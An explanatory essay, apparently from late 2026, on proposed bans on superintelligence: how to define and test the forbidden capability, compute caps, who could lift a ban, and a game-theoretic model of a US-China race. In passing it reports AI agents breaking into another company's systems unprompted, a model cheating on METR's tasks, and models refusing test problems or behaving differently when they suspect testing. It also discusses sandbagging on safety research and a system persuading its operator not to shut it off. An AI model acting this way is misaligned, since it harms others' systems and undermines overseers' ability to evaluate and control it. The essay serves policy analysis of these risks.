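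The journalist Timothy B. Lee found Plan A so implausible that he struggled to respond to it. He sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be almost all-powerful and people like him who do not. Alexander, who is on the other side, titled a 2025 article for the AI Futures Project *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. But he acknowledges that he would be wrong about everything if AI brought only "a few cool gee-whiz AI innovations in the 2040s".

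Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better defences are worth having whichever side is right, whereas restricting AI would do harm if it turned out to be a normal technology. A government could pay for those defences while negotiating a ban, and they would help against criminals using today's models. They would be much less useful against a system that was better at finding weaknesses than people were at fixing them.

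## Whether the forbidden capability can be defined and tested

Dean Ball objected in 2025 that a law would have to define superintelligence, and that a plausible definition could ban useful AI. His objection is easier to judge in December 2026, because AI is now close enough to several of the proposed thresholds to test them. A good definition would make clear whether existing systems are forbidden, and would let an inspector act before anyone finished building a forbidden one. The capability definitions that are clear about today's systems tend to be either very broad or likely to apply too late. Compute limits can be applied before a system is built, but they measure computing power rather than the capabilities people fear.

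### The definitions applied to today's AI

| What the rule covers | Where it comes from | Do today's leading models meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | 2025 statement | Clearly not | People still do better at several important tasks |
| AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Sanders and Casar's summary | Yes, on most readings | Models match professionals in several fields |
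| AI that beats people in most domains or tasks | The bill as introduced | Undecidable | The result depends on how a court lists the tasks |
| AI strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Aguirre's RT-3 licence | Probably | Models now work for hours without supervision |
| AI with any listed precursor trait | The bill as introduced | Yes | Models have hacked and deceived |
| A model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre's cap | None publicly known | The largest known run used half as much |
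| A model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues' cap | Yes | At least 50 models had passed it by mid-2025 |

Today's models are strongest where a computer can check the answer. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 tasks.

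The models do worse when they have to judge what research is worth doing. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' research with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing and about 77% for the researchers with one another.

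Some models also tend to guess when they should decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. A few weeks earlier, the firm had reported a rate of 4% for one of Google's models, so this weakness may not last.

These failures are enough to keep every current model outside the 2025 statement's definition. But the same strictness could also exclude a future system that did all of a laboratory's research and ran its business, but still chose poor questions in political science and a few other subjects. The phrase "essentially all" allows some exceptions without specifying how many. That doesn't matter while models are far from meeting the definition, but it could determine whether a system counts when one gets close, which is when governments would most need an answer.

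The bill as introduced already has this problem, because there is no natural way to count tasks. If a court lists ten tasks and a model beats people at four of them (mathematics, translation, drafting contracts and programming), the model is legal. If the prosecutor then persuades the court to count programming for websites, databases, phones and games as four separate tasks, the model beats people at seven of 13, which is most of them, and its owner could go to prison. Congress or an agency would therefore have to write the list.

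Aguirre's licensing test is easier to apply because he gives examples. He counts GPT-4 as strong in generality, and OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence because it matched human experts. GPT-4 lacked autonomy, but today's leading models have it. They work on programs for hours, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to.

By those examples, the leading models belong in his RT-3 tier. Nobody can yet give the safety guarantee that tier requires, so his licensing rules would probably have kept the current generation off the market, even though no model is known to have exceeded his compute cap. Today's models still fall short of his stricter definition of "full AGI", for much the same reasons that they don't meet the statement's definition.

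### Whether AI greatly accelerates AI research

Current models can hack and deceive, which is enough to meet the bill's precursor test. It is harder to establish whether they can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, the capability that matters most to supporters of a ban.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, and it provides the best evidence on this part of the forbidden capability. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The study also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. The person or model being tested only described experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI wrote and ran the code for every attempt. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

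Opus 5.5 did best. On average, it was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same result. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including the expert's pay.

A laboratory short of chips would value that highly, but the experiment leaves out much of what researchers do. The models did not have to decide which problems were worth solving, and a computer could score their answers within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four problems, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems this could have been chance. They also found no original ideas in 540 of the models' final answers, but the experts' answers contained none either, so this does not show that the models were less inventive than the experts.

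Other evidence is just as open to argument. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. A prosecutor could cite the fourfold increase, but the company could answer that contributors completed no such code on about 92% of days.

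In September, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 over ten business days to examine whether it would "dramatically" accelerate research at Anthropic. METR stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any particular threshold in the company's policies. An inspector enforcing the bill would have to verify compliance with a threshold, which the bill defines with the word "greatly", and the inspector's finding could determine whether someone goes to prison.

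*A Narrow Path* partly avoids the difficulty of defining and testing a forbidden capability by restricting what people do with AI. An inspector could check a laboratory's records without first assessing how capable its models are, but would still have to decide how much help from AI is too much.

### What test scores leave open

AI models have uneven abilities, so which one is most capable depends on the task. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index of software engineering. A regulator could average scores across tasks, but a model that was excellent at hacking and poor at everything else might then get a low score despite being dangerous.

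Progress on the same work can also appear faster or slower depending on the measure. In TasteVal, the models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, far faster than before. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no clear acceleration. Officials might see an emergency if they tracked efficiency but steady improvement if they tracked final scores.

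Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that Fable 5.1 was 1.68 times as efficient as the experts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81. Six attempts at each of seven problems were not enough to rule out that the model was worse than the experts. If the law set its limit at expert level, that result would not be enough for a prosecutor to prove a violation or for a company to prove compliance. Comparing a model with "all humans" would be harder still, since even 24 well-qualified recruits may not include the best person in the world at any of the problems.

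A capability measurement can depend more on scoring rules than on statistics. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a person would need. The model often cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* gives a result of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The second figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its test.

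A customer would want the lower figure, because a program that cheats is no use to them. The higher figure may be more relevant to a ban, because a system that breaks the rules to reach its goal has still reached it, and the ban is meant to prevent that kind of system.

A model may also do less in a test than it could do elsewhere. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to work on one of TasteVal's problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data. A wider problem is that models often suspect they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, bears on this problem. A model that passes a test of a dangerous ability certainly has it, but a model that has it may still fail, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

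### Knowing before the model exists

All these tests need a working model, but a ban on development has to apply before one exists. Aguirre explains that more training compute reliably improves a given type of model on clearly defined measures, but its effect on less clearly defined abilities is much harder to predict. A company could therefore be confident that its next model would predict text better without knowing whether it could also run a research project.

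Inspectors could test a model at intervals during training and stop the run if it came close to the forbidden capability. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow something like this for medium-sized training runs. This approach works if abilities appear gradually and the tests detect them, but by the time inspectors stop a run, the developer has already built most of the model.

A model's abilities can also change after training ends. Jaffe and Sherburn changed the software around Opus 5.0 so that it had to keep thinking between experiments. It could stop only when the current experiment finished or when it had written at least 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). With no further training, its results became statistically indistinguishable from those of Opus 5.5, a newer model, although it cost 42% more to run.

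This experiment shows why Sanders and Casar wanted their rule on easily modified systems, and why it would be hard to apply. The change needed no access to the model's weights, so any customer could have made it by writing a similar program. A regulator would have to test the model with every easy improvement someone might later think of.

### Counting compute instead

A compute cap avoids most of these difficulties. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector can check the total from the number of chips and the time they ran. That total is the same whether or not the model cheats on tests, refuses to answer or detects that it is being tested.

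An inspector would need access to the developer's records. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, ranges from 5×10²⁵ to 2×10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider could not tell from that range whether Anthropic had exceeded a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, though Anthropic presumably could from its own records.

With access, it is clear whether a model exceeds a compute cap, but the answer depends on where the cap is set. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, a level between the two caps in the table, by the start of 2027.

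Aguirre describes compute as "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk". A cap on compute can therefore fail if an AI system is capable without using much compute, or dangerous without being generally capable.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, illustrates the first kind of failure. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for the first stage of training alone, which happens to be Aguirre's cap. OpenAI instead chose a smaller model and put more work into the later stages of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on a range of tests. The cap would not have stopped this improvement.

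### How fast a cap wears out

Aguirre cites a 2.5-fold fall each year in the compute needed for image recognition. This matches the nine-month halving time reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), where the margin of error runs from four to 25 months. At that rate, a cap would have to fall tenfold about every two and a half years to keep out the same systems, and nearly a hundred-million-fold over the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims for. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would end up at about 10¹⁹, which a single H100 can perform in around three hours.

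Estimates for recent general-purpose models are mostly higher. In a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows how each rate would affect Aguirre's training cap.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for the cap to lose a factor of ten | Equivalent of 10²⁷ FLOP after 5 years | After 10 years |
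|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 3×10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 2.5 times (Aguirre's figure) | 2.5 years | 10²⁵ | 10²³ |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 1 year | 10²² | 10¹⁷ |
| 50 times | 7 months | 3×10¹⁸ | 10¹⁰ |

Ho's best guess is that after two years, developers could match a training run at the MIRI treaty's limit without needing permission. The rate MIRI cites implies about four years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if developers could eventually train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics card.

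The fastest rates cannot continue for long, though the estimates don't show when the fall will slow. An ordinary phone can do 10¹⁰ operations in well under a second, and nobody will train a powerful general model with so few.

They are also shaky as descriptions of the past. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon get nearly full marks on any given test, so researchers have to estimate trends from a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly reductions between twofold and 400-fold, with a median around ten, and called the method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* got 60× by giving some levels of ability more weight than others, while the median of the same data was about 16.

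Still, the compute needed is very likely falling quickly. Ho compares two OpenAI models trained with the same amount of compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer one does much better on a test covering dozens of academic subjects.

### Whether a cap would slow its own decline

Supporters of compute caps can fairly reply that researchers measured these falls while training runs were growing, and that some improvements help only in large runs. If a cap stopped the growth, much of the improvement might stop too.

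*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides the main evidence. It found that the transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM, an older network design, in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, two changes whose benefits grow with the scale of training. Smaller inventions contributed little.

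*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when developers have enough compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, AI's abilities would eventually stop improving, even if automated researchers kept finding better algorithms. In that case, a cap on compute would also restrain recursive self-improvement.

This is probably the strongest technical argument for a compute cap, but it rests on small experiments. The largest used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI's newsletter also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than gains from scale do. Developers could keep improving their data under a cap.

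They could also train small models to imitate large ones. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Aguirre's method of counting would account for this, but a cap on individual training runs would not. Researchers working under a permanent limit would also have good reason to look for methods suited to small runs, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* acknowledges. A cap would still lose its effect over time, though probably more slowly than Ho's tenfold figure suggests.

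### Compute spent while a model runs

Aguirre's separate cap on running speed would weaken too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of model performance falls five- to tenfold each year. Some of the fall comes from competition and cheaper chips, which do not affect a limit on operations per second. But better algorithms account for about a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, in a little over two years, a model running within the cap could match performance that now takes ten times as many operations per second.

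Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for any single output also includes the compute used to run the model, so a model could not work on one problem indefinitely. But a company that had used 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train a model could still run it on one problem at the maximum legal speed for 58 days before reaching the limit. An agency that wanted to prevent very long reasoning would need a much tighter limit on individual answers, separate from the limit on training.

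### Imprecise lines in other laws

Supporters of a ban can fairly say that critics are asking for more precision than the law usually has. A blood-alcohol limit is a proxy for dangerous driving. It stops some people who would have driven home safely and permits others who are too tired to drive, but few people consider this a reason to abolish it. Courts apply words like "reckless" and "reasonable" every day. Tegmark makes the same point with a comparison to child labour.

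On this view, a government should limit something it can measure, set the limit well below the dangerous level, and accept that this will forbid some harmless systems. It does not have to know exactly where superintelligence begins. xAI trained Grok 4 with about 500 times the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and did not produce a superintelligence, so that limit is very likely low enough to be safe for the algorithms used then.

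A compute cap could be badly out of date within two or three years, whereas the blood-alcohol limit for drivers needs little revision because alcohol affects them in much the same way as it did 40 years ago. Courts usually clarify vague words by deciding cases after somebody has been hurt, which would be too late if superintelligence killed everyone, as some people expect. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The Sanders-Casar bill is particularly at risk because it does not define "human performance" and carries 20-year sentences.

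The comparison with other laws therefore supports a ban of a few years, run by an agency that can change the limit, much more strongly than a permanent definition in a statute. Even that agency could easily set the limit wrong. If it lowered its compute cap by a factor of 2.5 each year while the compute needed fell tenfold each year, the cap would be 64 times too high after three years. The agency would do better to test the strongest models built under the cap, and to lower the cap sharply if they came close to doing AI research by themselves. Those tests would have all the faults of today's tests, but the models should still be well short of superintelligence, so a mistake would be easier to survive.

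## Who could lift the ban, and on what evidence

An agency that can change a compute limit also has to know when it may raise the limit, and somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The main proposals handle this very differently:

| Proposal | What would end the ban | Who decides | Could one group block it for ever? | Could one country lift it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Agreement among scientists, plus public consent | Not specified | Yes, including the public | Not specified |
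| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years spent building a science of intelligence | Legislatures at first, then the countries in the agreement | Not specified | Yes, until an international system is in place |
| Aguirre | Numerical or proved guarantees, plus a worldwide discussion | Regulators for AGI, humanity as a whole for superintelligence | Possibly, since nobody has said how the discussion would end | Yes, during the first stage |
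| Scher and colleagues' treaty | A decision by the treaty's Executive Council | The United States and China | Yes, either government | No, though either could let it weaken |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Nothing, short of repeal | Congress and the President | Yes, a large enough minority in Congress | Yes, because it is a national law |

### What each proposal would require

The 2025 statement leaves governments to choose who would judge the evidence, and its signatories have different tests in mind. In Hardin's press release, Jon Wolfsthal, who has served on the US National Security Council, wants no release until "developers and their funders" know that the technology cannot escape human control. That would leave the decision to the people with the most money at stake. Yoshua Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", even if someone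 misuses it. A superintelligence that obeyed a criminal's order to hurt people would fail Bengio's test, even though it was under human control.

Under *A Narrow Path*, the ban on superintelligence would not automatically end after 20 years. Andrea Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the plan's last phase would build "transformative AI, not super intelligence", so superintelligence could remain banned even if the plan fully succeeded. The 20 years are for developing a way to measure intelligence. Miotti compared the present situation to the time before thermometers, when people could feel that one thing was hotter than another but had no scale. With a scale and a theory behind it, developers could predict a model's abilities before training it.

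Aguirre would let a regulator accept a numerical guarantee of safety for AGI, but his standard for superintelligence is less exact. He thinks people may eventually choose to build controllable AGI, or may decide that machines should run the world, if they can convince themselves that the machines would do it better and treat them well. He wants deep scientific understanding and "meaningful global inclusive discussion" first, but he doesn't explain who would run the discussion or declare a result. Letting machines run the world would also mean deliberately giving up control, which the 2025 statement rules out.

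At the start of Aguirre's plan, one country could end its own restrictions without any new evidence that superintelligence has become safer. In the example in *Keep the Future Human*, the United States may lift its pause if other countries refuse to join, which may be a sensible bargaining position.

Scher and colleagues suggest that before lifting the treaty's restrictions, governments might want to see a field of alignment research with years of success, an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Governments could also add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These suggestions appear in their commentary, but the draft treaty's articles on amendment and duration don't mention them.

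The treaty would last indefinitely, and the United States and China could amend it by mutual agreement. Other members could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they could not vote. The two governments could therefore lift the ban without proof that superintelligence was safe, and either could keep the ban in place even if every scientist was convinced that it was.

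A veto could also weaken the ban. If better algorithms made the compute cap too high, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower it immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, both governments would have to approve the lower cap. If either refused, the old cap would return, and at Anson Ho's best guess of the rate of algorithmic progress, it would be ten times too high after a year. Leaving the treaty would be harder, because a country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

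The Sanders-Casar bill sets no condition for lifting its ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the ban as permanent, but Congress can repeal its own laws. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* reports that the moratorium in Sanders's March bill would last until Congress passed a safety law that "expressly terminates" it. Congress could end either measure by passing a law, without having to consult scientists first. The Sanders-Casar ban might therefore be one of the easiest to lift after an election, even though it sounds the strictest.

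Sanders's argument for the ban would no longer justify it if scientists learned to control a superintelligence, but the ban would remain in place. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes him asking whether people want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control".

Repeal in one country would also affect people who had no say in it. In *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, a signatory of the 2025 statement argues that unless superintelligence is developed under a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to prefer a treaty to a national law, even if the law is easier to pass.

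### How many scientists make a consensus

To apply the 2025 statement's first condition, a government would have to choose what to ask, which scientists to ask, and what share of them must agree. Much depends on those choices. For example, in the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

Suppose a government counts anyone who puts the risk below 10% as satisfied that superintelligence is safe, and that 20% of AI safety specialists and 85% of researchers at the companies building AI meet that threshold. The 20% and 85% are invented, but the two groups may well differ.

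| Who is on the panel | Share satisfied | More than half required | Two thirds required | Nine tenths required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference researchers only | 62% | Lift the ban | Keep it | Keep it |
| Half conference researchers, half safety specialists | 41% | Keep it | Keep it | Keep it |
| Half conference researchers, half company researchers | 74% | Lift the ban | Lift the ban | Keep it |

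Everyone's opinion is the same in every row. If lifting the ban took a simple majority and the rest of the panel came from conferences, safety specialists could keep the ban in place with about 29% of the seats. If it took nine tenths of the panel, any group slightly larger than a tenth could keep the ban in place indefinitely. With a lower requirement, the companies could get the ban lifted by getting enough of their own researchers onto the panel.

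The 10% cut-off is also far too high. Under it, most of the conference researchers would have lifted the ban in 2023, when nobody had a method for controlling superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already demand strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. A cut-off of one in a thousand would be closer to that practice, but the 38% figure doesn't show how many researchers would be below it.

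A survey of this kind asks people to forecast how AI will turn out. Someone might give a low estimate of the risk because they expect others to solve the safety problem in time, but that expectation doesn't justify lifting a ban before anyone has solved it. A panel would do better to ask whether a particular method keeps a particular system under control.

People who agree on the size of the risk might still disagree about what to do. In 2023, Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at between 10% and 25%. Bengio signed the call for a prohibition, while Amodei runs a company that is building the technology. The statement's second condition adds the public's judgement, which is hard to measure because poll answers depend on the wording of the question.

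### Whether anyone can learn safety without building superintelligence

Dean Ball objects that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Miotti's interviewer raised a similar doubt about waiting for a science of intelligence, as *A Narrow Path* proposes, because that science might come only from building. The interviewer said engineers have often built a product first, watched it fail and understood the theory later, as they did with the steam engine.

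Miotti replied that engineers can learn from a factory explosion because most people survive it. He also argued that researchers can learn something without a complete theory. They can start by comparing today's AI with people on real tasks, use the results to develop better measurements, and then move on to harder problems.

Tests on weaker systems can show that a safety method is not ready. Scher and colleagues note that users can still trick leading models into giving answers their developers tried to prevent. Preventing this should be easier than controlling a superintelligence, so a method that fails to prevent it has little chance of controlling one. Success on weaker systems is less informative, because a more capable system may find a way round a safeguard that they could not.

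A safety method's success would be more informative if researchers had predicted it. They would write down how the method should perform on a slightly stronger model, and the authorities would then allow someone to train that model and check. Several correct predictions would give some reason to trust the next one. The draft treaty would permit parts of this, since its technical body could test models trained below the cap and authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations.

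Aguirre is sceptical of working up in steps. He imagines a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover might seem to work, but General Motors would not end up doing what the fern wants. If each of ten handovers had a 95% chance of preserving the instructions, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time.

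He is criticizing the companies' plan to have each AI align the next, and the analogy works well against that plan. It works less well against a process in which people stop for years between steps and examine the results themselves. But at some point the next system would be too capable for people to check, and they would have to judge it by results from earlier, quite different systems.

One commenter on *The Checklist*, an Anthropic researcher's 2024 plan for AI safety, suggests gaining time at that point to make sure that people have AI systems they can safely defer to, and then giving those systems enough time to work out what to do next. Deferring to AI systems might be the only practical way to assess a superintelligence. It would also mean that those systems judged much of the evidence for lifting the ban.

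Testing alone could not produce the numerical guarantee Aguirre wants. If a system has a probability *p* of failing in each independent trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Those trials would have to resemble real use, which is hard to arrange if the system can detect that it is being tested. Nobody could safely run them on a system whose first serious failure might kill everyone.

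Mathematical proof would avoid the need for so many trials. Miotti gave software for military helicopters as an example, and said engineers need not prove everything about a system. They could prove that its core parts behave correctly under stated assumptions, such as limited compute and no internet connection. The assumptions are the weak point, because a proof that the off-switch works is little help if the system can persuade its operator never to press it.

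Ball is probably right that complete evidence would require the finished system. But a ban can still allow a lot of useful research, and governments need only enough evidence to justify the next step. If they can never justify the last step, Ball would see that as a drawback of the ban, while its supporters would see it as a good reason not to build superintelligence.

### What today's safety evidence lacks

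Plans that rely on AI to do safety research need a way to tell whether the AI is really trying. If a model does worse work on safety research than on other research without disclosing it, its developer could discover this by giving the model matched tasks, half presented as safety research and half as research into making AI more capable.

A panel that received original safety research from the model would have no matching task to compare it with. If the model had not made a proper effort, the panel might mistakenly conclude that a control method had failed or that no flaw existed.

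Tests on weaker systems might not reveal the problem either. If an earlier model worked equally well on both kinds of task, researchers might reasonably expect its successor to do the same, but the successor could learn during its own training to do one kind less well than the other.

Safety evidence would have to improve in at least two ways. Researchers would need to predict how a new model will behave before they train it, and be right across several generations of models. They would also need to detect when a model deliberately does poor work on tasks where nobody knows the correct answer.

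Experts who are reassured about current models may still worry about superintelligence. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, for example, judges today's models to be low-risk but personally puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. He has no way to measure that number, and other experts would give different ones. Still, a scientific consensus would presumably have to include people like him, and they would need evidence about systems much stronger than today's.

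### When a conditional ban becomes a permanent one

Opponents can argue that a ban with a condition nobody can meet amounts to a permanent ban. Stuart Russell would disagree, since he considers the 2025 statement a demand for safety measures rather than a ban, but some of his fellow signatories have made statements that support the opponents' argument. The actor Stephen Fry said in Hardin's press release that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists can never truthfully agree that it is controllable, so the first condition will never be met.

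Aguirre comes close to the same conclusion. He cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems which holds, roughly, that a controller needs as many ways to respond as the system it controls has ways of varying. A person would have far too few to control a superintelligence, and Aguirre writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact". In a footnote he leaves some hope that a general intelligence built by completely different methods could have mathematically provable safety properties.

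The law is less decisive than he suggests. A passenger can stop a train with the emergency brake without being able to drive it, and people might likewise keep a few reliable limits on a system they could not direct in detail. No one knows whether any such limit would hold against a superintelligence. Bengio still seems to see superintelligence as a goal, and he evidently thinks this question is worth investigating.

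Who could lift a ban, and on what evidence, affects how much people would lose under it. In Nick Bostrom's calculation, never building superintelligence is much harder to justify than waiting ten years, at least for the sake of people alive today. Someone who supports a ban because they expect it to be temporary should therefore want to know what would end it. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders could shorten.

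Governments could make it clearer that a ban is conditional by naming the panel and the evidence it needs, and by requiring the panel to publish a decision at fixed intervals. The treaty's three-yearly conferences would suit these decisions if the draft tied them to the conditions in its commentary. The panel could also approve one design at a time. If somebody proved that a new kind of AI was safe, as Aguirre hopes, governments could permit that kind and still forbid superintelligence made with today's neural networks.

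## Whether rival states would agree to a ban and keep it

The United States and China would both have to accept a worldwide ban and keep to it for years. Many critics think neither would, because they see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues quote that argument and answer it with a mathematical model in which halting can serve each country's own interest. Aguirre and another of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute.

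### The race as a game

In the model, two equally capable states each choose to race or to halt. Getting superintelligence first and safely is worth 1. Seeing the rival do so is worth 0, if the winner takes everything. Losing control of a superintelligence costs both states the same amount, whoever built it. Suppose that cost is also 1, so that disaster is as bad as victory is good. State A can then expect these payoffs:

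| | State B halts | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A halts** | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| **State A races** | 0.57 | 0.28 |

If state B halts, state A does better by racing (a payoff of 0.57) than by halting (0.50). If B races, A also does better by racing (0.28 against 0.06). B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 0.28, although each would get 0.50 if both halted. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a ban have in mind.

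### How the cost of losing control changes the result

Roussel and colleagues calculate a state's payoff as

*p*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*)[*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*].

Here *p* is the state's chance of winning, *s* is its chance of keeping control of a superintelligence it had built, and *r* is its rival's chance of doing the same. *C* is the harm from losing control. *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.

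A state that halts takes every precaution, so its *s* is 1. A state that races has an *s* of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. Skipping precautions also makes it faster. Equal rivals who make the same choice each win half the time, but when one races and the other halts, the racer's chance of winning rises to 82%. A lone racer's expected payoff is therefore 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which gives the 0.57 in the table when *C* is 1.

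Raising *C* changes the best choice:

| Cost of losing control | Both halt | Lone racer | Lone halter | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Halt |

At a cost of 3, a state gets 0.50 if it keeps a joint halt and 0.33 if it breaks it, so neither state gains by cheating. But a state that expects its rival to cheat does better by racing too, which yields −0.03, than by halting alone, which yields −0.19. In this situation, which the paper calls "Trust", both governments want a joint halt, but suspicion alone could prevent it.

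With these settings, a joint halt becomes stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. At about 8.9 times, halting becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. Both thresholds fall if winning matters less. They are 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefit. They also fall if the outcome of the race is less predictable, because cutting corners then gives a smaller advantage. Doubling the model's measure of uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

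A government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if control fails could easily judge disaster to be more than 8.9 times as bad as victory is good. The probability of disaster is much harder to agree on. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, including the 2023 one that Scher and colleagues cite, but the answers also fit quite different figures. If racing gave the same speed advantage but the risk were only Dean Ball's 0.01%, a joint halt would be stable only if disaster were about 3,900 times as bad as victory is good.

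If one state is far enough ahead of its rival, there is a range of costs at which only the leader should halt. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. It should halt once the cost passes about 1.4, even if the other state races. The state behind should keep racing until the cost reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

### What the model leaves out

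The model's "halt" is much milder than the bans that campaigners propose, under which nobody would build superintelligence. In the model, a state that halts can still win, but more slowly and with perfect safety, which is why a joint halt is worth 0.50.

In a simple variant of the model, governments value today's balance of power at 0.50, halfway between winning and losing, and a lone cheat is certain to succeed. A joint ban is then stable once the harm from a disaster, *C*, passes about 2.3, so the main result survives, but the case for stopping alone does not. A state that stops while its rival races gets −0.15*C*, while one that races too gets 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Racing is better by 0.425 however large *C* is, because the danger is the same either way and a state that races has a chance of winning.

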